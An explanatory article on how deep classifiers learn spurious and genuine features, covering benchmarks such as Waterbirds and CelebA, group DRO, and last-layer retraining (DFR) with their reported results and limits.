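# Genuine and spurious features in deep networks: whether both are learned, and whether training can shift reliance toward the genuine ones

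## What are genuine and spurious features, and when does a network rely on one?

People often photograph hummingbirds at feeders. An image classifier, a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new one shows, can therefore learn to associate both the bird's appearance and the feeder with the label "hummingbird". The bird's shape is a genuine feature, a property of the input that belongs to the class itself. Many papers call this a "core" or "invariant" feature. The feeder is a spurious feature because it co-occurs with the class in the training data without belonging to it, and the classifier has learned to treat it as evidence for the class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) examined ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, and found a feeder in 15% of its hummingbird pictures and part of one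 in another 15%. They also collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird".

Most such classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of arithmetic. Only the end of the chain matters for now. The layers before the last one turn an image x into a vector of numbers φ(x), the representation; in the network that Neuhaus and colleagues examined it has 2,048 entries. The last layer is a linear map. For each class k it multiplies every entry of the representation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, which yields one score per class, the logit:

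f_k(x) = w_k1·φ_1(x) + w_k2·φ_2(x) + … + w_kD·φ_D(x) + b_k

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the weights in all layers to minimise the average loss over the training examples. The loss on an example is small if the network gives the correct label a high probability. It is computed the same way whether the network uses a genuine feature, such as a beak, or a spurious one, such as a feeder, so training gives weight to either if doing so lowers the loss.

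### Correlated, spurious, harmful

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish three conditions that people tend to conflate when they call a feature "spurious". For the class "hummingbird", a feeder is a correlated feature if feeders and hummingbirds often appear in the same images but some feeder images contain no hummingbird. This depends only on the images, not on any classifier. The feeder becomes a spurious feature once a particular classifier uses it as a sign of the class. It becomes a harmful spurious feature if it triggers the prediction "hummingbird" on its own, with no hummingbird present.

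A spurious feature can cause two kinds of error. In a "spurious class extension", the classifier assigns the class to images that contain only the feature, as with the empty feeder. In the other kind, two classes share the feature, and the classifier favors the class that had it more often in training. For example, water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, and a classifier can label images of one class as the other because of the jet. The feeder causes both kinds of error, since the classifiers also label bees on a feeder as hummingbirds.

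Neuhaus and colleagues add that people use context too, so a spurious feature need not be a fault. They also note that a class extension may not change test accuracy. A test set from the same source as the training set will seldom contain an empty feeder.

### Why "genuine" resists a clean definition

Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that a proper definition of spurious features "is difficult". Genuine features are no easier to define. The literature uses at least three criteria, which mostly agree on birds but disagree elsewhere.

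*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal criterion: a feature is spurious if it predicts the label but has no causal relation to it. A genuine feature would then be a causal parent of the label, something that makes the label what it is. This criterion suits photographs that somebody labelled by looking at the bird, but it suits medicine less well. In one of the datasets, the task is to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from chest X-rays, and many of the sick patients have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Izmailov and colleagues class the drain as non-causal, but the disease is the reason for the drain, so the two are causally related. The collapse visible on the X-ray is also an effect of the disease, so neither feature is a causal parent of it. The main difference is that somebody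 had already diagnosed the patient before the drain went in, and whether that matters depends on what the classifier is for.

Stability is the second criterion. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) build a toy problem in which the genuine feature's correlation with the label stays the same from training to test, while the spurious feature's correlation changes. One can measure stability by comparing several environments, which are parts of the data where the spurious correlation has different strengths, but the result depends on which environments one has. If photographers everywhere hang up feeders, the feeder passes the test despite being spurious, and a genuine feature can fail if one hospital's scanner blurs it.

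The remaining criterion is what people mean by the class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes spurious correlations as patterns that predict the target in the training data but are irrelevant to the true labelling function. In practice, that function is usually some person's judgement. Neuhaus and colleagues apply the criterion directly. A human labeller marked a feature as spurious when the images that represented it consistently showed an object foreign to the class. A second labeller confirmed 322 of the 337 features that the first had marked, so the criterion seems workable for everyday objects. Most experiments in this field use it, whatever definition their introductions give. Its drawback is that a training algorithm receives inputs and labels, and neither records what the labeller had in mind.

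Even when researchers agree that a feature is spurious, they still have to decide what a network should do with it. As far as Izmailov and colleagues know, the X-ray collection has no healthy patients with a drain, so using the drain need not make predictions worse for other patients. They did not try to stop the model from using the drain, but they wanted it to also work for sick patients who have none.

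### In the data, in the representation, in the output

"The network learned the feeder" can mean three things, and each needs its own test.

A feature is present in the data if it appears there and correlates with the class, which can be checked by counting images. It is decodable if a simple linear classifier can predict it from the network's representation. To test this, one freezes the trained network, computes the representation φ(x) for a set of images, and fits a new linear classifier to predict the feature. The network relies on the feature if its own output changes with the feature. To test this, one alters the feature in the input, or compares accuracy on images where the feature agrees with the class and images where it does not.

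The logit formula shows why a feature can be decodable from the representation even if the network doesn't rely on it. Suppose one entry of the representation tracks the bird's shape and another tracks the feeder, so that both are decodable. Setting the feeder entry's weight to zero for every class ends the network's reliance on the feeder but leaves the representation unchanged. However, the network can't rely on the feeder without representing it, because the input affects the logits only through the representation. Evidence that a network relies on the spurious feature therefore shows that it represents that feature, but not whether it also represents the genuine one.

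Izmailov and colleagues measure both reliance and decodability in the same networks. The original network's accuracy on awkward examples indicates reliance. Its accuracy after they fit a new last layer on balanced held-out data, a procedure called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), indicates how well the genuine feature can be decoded. They also fit linear classifiers to predict the spurious feature.

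### A worked example with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the representation hold just two numbers, each also +1 or −1. The spurious feature s equals the label in 95% of training examples. The genuine feature g equals it in 90%. Given the label, the two go wrong independently of each other. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that y is +1:

log-odds = ln(0.95/0.05)·s + ln(0.90/0.10)·g = ln 19·s + ln 9·g = 2.94·s + 2.20·g

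No other predictor has a lower average loss on these data, so standard training moves toward these weights. When s and g agree, the log-odds have magnitude 5.14 and the predictor is more than 99% confident. When they conflict, the log-odds favour s by 0.75, so the predictor always follows the spurious feature, with 68% confidence. Its accuracy is therefore 95% overall, 100% where the spurious feature is right, and 0% where it is wrong.

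The genuine feature never changes a decision here, but it has a substantial weight because training minimises loss rather than errors. With s alone, the average loss is 0.199 (in natural logarithms). Adding g lowers it to 0.119, because the predictor's confidence rises when the features agree and falls when they conflict. Standard training therefore favours representing the genuine feature even when doing so doesn't improve accuracy.

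A predictor that ignored s would be 90% accurate whether or not s agreed with the label. Worst-case accuracy would rise from 0% to 90% and average accuracy would fall by five points, but the loss would rise to 0.325, so minimising average loss on the original data will not produce this predictor. Training on balanced data, where s matches the label half the time, will produce it, because the weight on s becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 while the weight on g stays at 2.20. The representation is the same two numbers in both cases, and only the weight on s changes.

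Real networks have to extract their features from pixels or words, whereas the example supplies them directly. The species in a bird photograph completely determines the label, so the 90% is best read as a measure of how well a network recognises the bird. Ease of fitting matters as well as reliability. In the toy problem of Idrissi and colleagues, the genuine feature matches the label perfectly, while the spurious one has a correlation of only 0.8. But the spurious feature has four times the scale, so gradient training fits it much faster, and there are also 1,200 noise features. Under standard training, the network relied on the spurious feature for most examples and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. A network can therefore rely on a spurious feature because it predicts the training labels more accurately than the genuine one, or merely because it is easier to fit.

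### Groups, worst-group accuracy and four test sets

To see such failures, one has to split the data into groups of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. A minority group is a rare group in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy across all groups. In the two-feature example, it is 0% for the standard predictor and 90% for the balanced one.

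Four test sets are standard in this field. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto other backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. They also divided two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI, into groups. CelebA holds photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and negation words in the second sentence are correlated with contradiction. CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, comes from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020). Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, still used these four as the standard benchmarks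 in December 2025. The last column below gives the worst-group accuracy of standard training as Izmailov and colleagues measured it, without tuning for the worst group.

| Test set | Class to predict | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land, 56 | 68.9% |
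| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | blond men, 1,387 | 44.0% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, entailment or neutral | negation words | 206,175 | entailment with negation, 1,521 | 67.5% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 269,038 | toxic, no identity mentioned, 12,731 | 61.0% |

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a network relies on a spurious feature. Networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way scored 97.3% on average on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, they scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

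Papers disagree about the sizes of the Waterbirds groups. Kirichenko and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues list 3,498 waterbirds on water, 184 waterbirds on land, 56 landbirds on water and 1,057 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land. The other groups are then 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water and 1,057 waterbirds on water, which is also how Izmailov and colleagues list them. Both assignments satisfy the 95% rule, so we have to rely on the statement by Sagawa and colleagues to choose between them.

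The four correlations differ a good deal in strength. Waterbirds tests a method against an unusually clean and strong shortcut, since 98.4% of training images with a land background show a landbird. In MultiNLI, according to Idrissi and colleagues, 76% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. In CelebA, only 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so "woman" is far from sufficient for "blond" and the main problem is that blond men are scarce. In CivilComments, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

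Other dataset quirks affect how comparable results are. Waterbirds contains known label errors, which Hill and colleagues leave uncorrected, as is usual. Its validation and test sets divide each class equally between the two backgrounds, unlike its training set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. CivilComments has a four-group version, which merges eight identity categories into one yes-or-no feature, and a sixteen-group version, which keeps them separate. On the *WILDS* version, a small language model with standard training scores 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group, according to figures that *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reproduces.

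A low worst-group score is also only indirect evidence that a network relies on a spurious feature. When only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, a network may do badly on that group partly because it memorised them. The standard networks trained by Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image in the group correctly but still did badly on new ones.

### Group DRO, the fully annotated reference method

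If someone has labelled the group of every training example, the obvious remedy is to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

standard training: minimise the average of the loss over all examples

group DRO: minimise the maximum, over groups, of the average loss within the group

In the two-feature example, this gives the balanced solution without changing the data. A positive weight on s helps the groups where s is right and hurts those where it is wrong. A negative weight does the reverse, so the maximum is lowest when the weight is zero.

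The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues assigns each group a weight, with the group weights summing to one. At each step, it takes training examples, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each example's update to the network by its group's weight.

On its own, group DRO barely helps a network large enough to fit every training example, because fitting them all brings both the average loss and the worst group's loss close to zero. With ordinary settings, its accuracy on the worst CelebA group was 41.1%, the same as with standard training. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early. With the best settings they found, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average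 accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, the same kind of trade-off as in the two-feature example.

The method can help even when the group labels are imperfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. The method still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and comparable settings, and 37.8% with standard training.

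Group DRO is better treated as a reference point than as an upper bound, as many papers treat it, because simpler methods that use the same labels sometimes match it. When Idrissi and colleagues just discarded examples until all groups were the same size, they got 89.1% on Waterbirds, against 87.1% for their own run of group DRO, a difference within the error bars.

### Five levels of human information

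Labelling the group of every training example takes a lot of work, and someone must already know the spurious feature. Most later proposals claim to need less group information, but it is often unclear how much less, so it helps to distinguish five levels.

1. Group labels on all training data. Group DRO needs these, and so does balancing the groups by discarding or reweighting examples.
2. Group labels on held-out data that serve to fit weights. DFR works at this level: the main training run uses no group labels, and the new last layer uses a smaller set with equal-sized groups.
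3. Group labels used only to choose hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the learning rate or the moment to stop training. Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra copies of the examples that a first one got wrong, uses no group labels in training but normally relies on them here.
4. Human judgements about features, not images. Neuhaus and colleagues had a person look at about ten candidate features per ImageNet class, found by a method called neural PCA. This took some 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all.
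5. Class labels only. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) proposes refitting the last layer on data with equal-sized classes, which takes no group labels for the refitting itself, though it trails DFR on CelebA and MultiNLI.

Papers regularly present the third level as the fifth, describing a method as needing no group labels when its settings come from a validation set that has them. The difference is large. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy, standard training reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 60.0% and 68.9% in the untuned runs. That comparison is loose because set-ups differ between papers, but Idrissi and colleagues also ran a controlled one. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four test sets fell by 15.6 points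 for standard training, 14.9 for group DRO and 19.7 for Just Train Twice. With group labels available for tuning, the gap between standard training and group DRO was only 7 points. On these test sets, using group labels to choose the model improved worst-group accuracy about twice as much as using them during training.

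## Do networks that rely on spurious features still learn the genuine ones?

Suppose a classifier mistakes most waterbirds on land for landbirds. Its representation may contain too little information about the bird, because the background alone kept the training loss low. Or the representation may contain enough information about the bird, but the last layer gives the background more weight. Fixing the first problem requires retraining the whole network, probably on different data, while fixing the second requires only fitting a new last layer, which takes minutes. Much of the earlier work attributed such errors to the representation, but Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2022 that the last layer's weights are usually the cause.

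### Birds without backgrounds

In their simplest experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tested trained networks without changing them. They started from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it further on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images, and on one version with the birds against plain grey. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds with the background replaced by grey.

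| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% (no minority examples) | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained at 95% gains 20 points when the background is removed, and the one that never saw a minority example gains more than 55. Both end up within two points of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Both networks kept their original last layer, and their outputs follow the bird when no background competes with it, so this is evidence about reliance as well as representation.

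Kirichenko and colleagues computed logits for the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The bird and background logits add up to roughly the full-image logits, as they do in the two-feature predictor, which suggests that the two features compete through their separate contributions to the sum.

The 73.8% is hard to interpret on its own. The network in the bottom row of the table trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scores just 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar scenery evidently lowers scores for other reasons too. The balanced network is a fairer comparison because it saw the same kinds of scenery without the correlation, and it scored 91.9%.

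The result also holds when the task is to name the background and the bird is the spurious feature. A network trained at 95% correlation scored 77.4% on the worst group of ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. A network trained at 100% correlation scored 36.1% and 92.7%. The failures on Waterbirds can therefore be explained without assuming a special preference for backgrounds.

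### Dominoes: an easy digit above a harder picture

The Waterbirds result may not hold more generally, because the network had already seen many birds in ImageNet and a bird may not be much harder to recognise than a lake. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a smaller network, a ResNet-20 with random initial weights, on images called Dominoes, which stack one picture on another. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which even a linear classifier can tell apart. The bottom half determines the label and comes in three versions: a handwritten 7 or 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a photograph of a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). In training, the top half agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images.

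At 100% correlation, the network scores 0% on the worst group in all three versions because it predicts from the digit when the halves conflict. Shah and colleagues had already observed this, and called relying entirely on the simplest feature "extreme simplicity bias". But they had looked only at the network's output at 100% correlation, which cannot show whether the representation encodes the bottom half.

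Blacking out the top half is an imperfect test here because the network may still use that half when it is black. A black rectangle looks more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also decoded the genuine feature with a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities). They fitted it on held-out images with equal-sized groups and measured its worst-group accuracy on new images.

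In all three versions, the decoded accuracy at 95% and 99% correlation nearly matched that of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. At 100% correlation, it stayed high for the digits and the clothes, even though the original networks scored 0%. It fell sharply for the cars and trucks.

To test how much of this the networks had learned from the bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves only, then fitted a new last layer to the complete images. Although these networks had been trained without any 7s, coats or trucks, the new layers reached 92.5% accuracy when the bottom picture was a digit, 92.1% when it was clothing and 61.4% when it was a vehicle, where guessing gives 50%. Stroke and edge detectors learned for telling 0 from 1 apparently also help to distinguish other kinds of pictures.

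Decoding from the 95% and 99% networks beats this control in every version, so those networks learned the genuine feature. At 100%, only MNIST-MNIST clearly beats it, with 99% against 92%. Clothes can be decoded well from the 100% networks, but no better than from a network that never saw any clothes. So only MNIST-MNIST gives good evidence that a network can score 0% on the worst group and still have learned the genuine feature from its training images.

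Another experiment, on coloured digits, shows a more gradual decline. The task has five classes, each a pair of digits with its own colour. With no correlation between colour and class, a small network scored 94.5% on the worst group. As the correlation rose from 80% to 95%, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.1% to 40.8%, but a new last layer raised these scores to 93.8% and 91.6% respectively. At correlations of 99.5% and 100%, the original network scored 0%, and a new last layer raised this to 80.4% and 77.3% respectively. Some of the genuine feature is lost as exceptions to the correlation become rare, and some of what remains at 100% may again be general-purpose stroke detection.

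Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the genuine feature can be decoded well if the spurious correlation is below 100% or if the two features differ less in difficulty than digits and photographs do. Perfect correlation is also a problem in recent theory. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose genuine feature is an exclusive-or, meaning that the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. The spurious feature is linear, which makes it much easier to learn. The two features compete during training, and the spurious one eventually suppresses the genuine one and inevitably dominates when the correlation is maximal.

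The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, on synthetic data with complex genuine features and simple spurious ones. Refitting the last layer of a three-layer network showed that the genuine features were more decodable after training with Adam than with SGD, and the spurious ones less so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained all their image networks with SGD, so their results may understate how well other training methods would preserve genuine features, though one synthetic task is weak evidence for this.

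### Deep Feature Reweighting, step by step

Decoding turns into a repair if one keeps the new classifier, which is what DFR does. Kirichenko and colleagues carry it out as follows.

1. Train the network on all the training data in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Compute the representation φ(x) of each held-out example, and rescale every entry to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
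3. Balance the held-out data. Keep the smallest group whole and draw equally many examples at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the representation, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Choose the strength of the penalty, λ, by worst-group accuracy on one half of the held-out data after fitting on the other half, and then refit on all of it.
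5. Repeat the final fit with ten different balanced samples, average the weights, and use the average as the new last layer.

Each fit in step 4 solves

minimise over W and b: average of loss(W·φ(x) + b, y) over the balanced sample + λ · (sum of |w| over all weights)

A penalty of this form, known as an L1 penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero. This helps because the balanced sample is tiny. The smallest held-out group on Waterbirds has 133 images, which leaves only about 500 examples to fit the weights on 2,048 entries. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits also raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA, from 85% for a single fit to 88.6%.

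The table gives worst-group accuracy first and mean accuracy second. Kirichenko and colleagues compute the mean by weighting each group by its share of the training data.

| Test set | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
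| CivilComments (sixteen groups) | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR performs about as well as group DRO overall. It does better on Waterbirds and worse on MultiNLI, and the differences on CelebA and CivilComments are smaller than the variation between runs. Mean accuracy falls by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments. The two-feature example predicts some loss.

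DFR needs group labels only on the held-out set, but it fits weights to those examples, while group DRO uses them only to choose settings. DFR therefore has some extra data to learn from. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced sample from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. They attribute the drop to the network having already fitted the few minority examples in its training set, so that it represents them differently from new ones. A last layer trained on those representations then receives unfamiliar inputs at test time.

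They checked this by leaving minority groups out of the main training run and using them only to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy before retraining dropped sharply, to 31.9% on Waterbirds, 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. After retraining it rose to 89.9%, 89.0% and 66.5%, matching or beating the version that used minority examples in both stages. In the main CivilComments training data, every toxic comment mentioned an identity and no harmless comment did. Even with this 100% correlation, the representation kept enough information for a new last layer to use, although this network had been pretrained on other English text.

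Because there were so few examples, retraining more than the last layer did not help and could make the results worse. On the held-out data for Waterbirds, refitting the last two layers gave 93.1%, the same as refitting the last layer alone. Refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and training every layer from scratch gave 35.6%.

### What group DRO improves

Group DRO changes the training of every layer, so one might expect it to produce a better representation. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks from both kinds of training. Before retraining, group DRO scored 90.6% on the worst Waterbirds group and standard training 68.8%. Afterwards the scores were 90.0% and 91.1%. The 22-point advantage had disappeared, which means that it lay mostly in the weights of the last layer. The other standard test sets behaved similarly:

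| Test set | Standard training | With new last layer | Group DRO | With new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

On these test sets, a new last layer barely changed the best group DRO networks or made them slightly worse, so their own last layers must already have been close to optimal. The three-point drop on CivilComments also shows that DFR doesn't always find the best last layer, so its score is a lower bound on what the representation allows. Differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

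Early stopping also mainly affects the last layer's weights. The group DRO figures above come from networks that Izmailov and colleagues saved at their best point in training. Without early stopping, group DRO scored 68.5% on Waterbirds and 66.3% on CelebA, but retraining the last layer raised the same networks to 88.2% and 90.4%. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights throughout the network, shows the same pattern. On CelebA, standard training without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tried, about five points below the best, but the highest after the last layer was retrained. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs strong regularisation to work. Going by these results, the regularisation mostly keeps the last layer from relying on the spurious feature.

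Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about domain generalisation, where a network trains on several kinds of data and is tested on a new kind. They trained a ResNet-50 on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a new linear layer on data that included labelled examples from the test domain. They call this "cheating", since a real user would not have those labels. This layer beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 points. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained on the test domain, though it fell about five points short on a few domains. The same method did not reliably work on a pretrained network without further training, so ordinary training on the other domains must have contributed the useful features.

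### Did the training supply the feature, and does the network use it?

All the decoding results are limited evidence that standard training *learns* genuine features, because the new last layer is trained on labelled, balanced data and may pick out information that the original network never used. In the Dominoes control, for example, the network was trained only to tell 0 from 1, yet a new last layer can still separate coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy. This limitation hardly matters for repair, since a feature that the original network ignored is as useful for that purpose as one that it used.

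Only tests that leave the last layer unchanged can show that a network uses a feature. These include the grey-background test and the blacked-out Dominoes test at 95% and 99% correlation, where the networks did well on the bottom half alone. A network that fails when the spurious input is masked may still represent the genuine feature, since a different readout could recover it, as *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out.

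A second worry is that the network may have learned the bird features from ImageNet, before it trained on the task. One can check this by fitting a new last layer to a pretrained network that never trained on the task, and to a network trained on the task from random initial weights. The worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds and CelebA come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and those for MultiNLI come from Izmailov and colleagues, who used BERT-Base, a small language model.

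| Test set | Pretraining only | Pretraining and training on the task | Training on the task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.7% | 92.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA | 73.1% | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| MultiNLI | 37.4% | 73.8% | 45.4% |

The worry is justified on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% from ImageNet features alone, within about four points of the final result, and they conclude that nobody should use Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning. Without ImageNet pretraining, the new last layer gets 53.9%, little better than chance. But 4,795 images may be too few to learn bird features from scratch under any conditions, so this result isn't evidence that the correlation suppressed them. ImageNet may also account for much of the 94% from the network trained without minority examples, since its bird features could have survived training on Waterbirds without owing much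 to it.

CelebA provides much stronger evidence that networks relying on spurious features still learn the genuine ones. A network trained from random weights scored 39.8% on the worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 85.0%, well above what ImageNet features allow. So standard training produced a decodable representation of hair colour even though the network classified blond men poorly. However, hair colour is an easy genuine feature to learn, and the training set was large, with 162,770 images.

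MultiNLI falls in between. With three classes, the 37.4% before training on the task is close to guessing, and training nearly doubles it. But training from scratch reaches only 45.4%, so the network needs its earlier knowledge of English. Negation words also became more decodable during training, from 69.9% to 83.6%. The network therefore learned more about both features at once, which is the most direct evidence in either paper that they coexist. However, the network's own last layer was already within about nine points of the retrained one, so poor weighting explains less on this test set than on any other.

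Izmailov and colleagues added satellite images and chest X-rays because neither looks like the photographs in ImageNet, so transfer should help less. The satellite task is recognising 62 types of building or land use, and the groups are regions of the world. Training on the satellite images made the classes more decodable for every network they tried. A new last layer raised accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 41.6% after standard training and from 33.1% to 42.5% after group DRO. But the training images date from before 2016 and the held-out and test images from later, so part of the gain comes from adapting to newer images. The satellite results support the claim that standard training learns useful features on unfamiliar kinds of images, but they don't test whether a genuine feature survives next to a spurious one, because the goal is for the network to do well in every region, not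 to ignore the region.

The X-rays are only a weak test of whether the network learned the genuine features. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Patients are grouped by whether they have a chest drain, and a new last layer raised the AUC for the harder group from 68.8% to 71.6%. Because the collection has no known healthy patients with a drain, Izmailov and colleagues could not balance the groups and fitted the layer to all the held-out data. They suspect that the original last layer already weighted the features about right. Or the representation may contain little about the collapsed lung beyond what the network already used. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

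A third problem is that the new layer may predict the label without using the genuine feature. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that, on several datasets, spurious features alone separated the classes about as well as genuine features alone. Balancing the groups keeps the layer from relying on a spurious feature, but only if somebody has labelled that feature. On CelebA, a new layer trained on groups balanced by gender could still use anything else that tends to accompany blond hair.

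### Where a new last layer falls short

This can go wrong with skin images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced DFR on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6%. They then applied it to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the held-out and test sets.

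DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but the patch had made little difference to the original network's accuracy on malignant lesions, which was 65.0% with one. The original network's errors on these lesions more likely arose because only 12% of the training images were malignant. Balanced data made the new layer more likely to predict malignancy, and accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose further, to 98.6%, possibly because the new layer learned to tell pasted patches, which appeared only on malignant images, from real ones.

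Le and colleagues also mapped the image regions that activate individual entries of the representation. Some entries responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the patch or to irrelevant areas, and DFR had set their weights to zero. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these. A last layer can change such an entry's weight, but it can't keep the response to the lesion and remove the response to the patch unless it can use other entries to cancel the latter. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are only a rough guide, and the maps show selected examples from one dataset.

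ImageNet classifiers show the limit on a larger scale. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow shape when the two conflict, as in an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 21.4% and refitted its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by style transfer. Shape bias rose to 34.0%, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained from scratch on the stylised images has a shape bias of 81.4%.

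Reweighting achieved about a fifth of the change that full training did. The gap could mean that the ImageNet network never learned good shape features, or that its entries mix shape with texture in a way that no set of weights can separate. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. The gap is smaller when training uses ordinary and stylised images together. A network trained from scratch on both has a shape bias of 34.7%, and reweighting gets 30.6% with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Much of the 81.4% shape bias therefore seems to depend on training without ordinary textures.

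Reliance on backgrounds in natural photographs is also hard to remove. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a set of ImageNet images built by Xiao and colleagues, which covers nine broad classes and includes a version with the objects on random backgrounds. On that version, a network whose last layer was fitted to the original photographs predicted the background's class instead of the object's in 14.8% of cases. Refitting the last layer on images with mixed backgrounds reduced this to 11.2%, so most of the errors remained.

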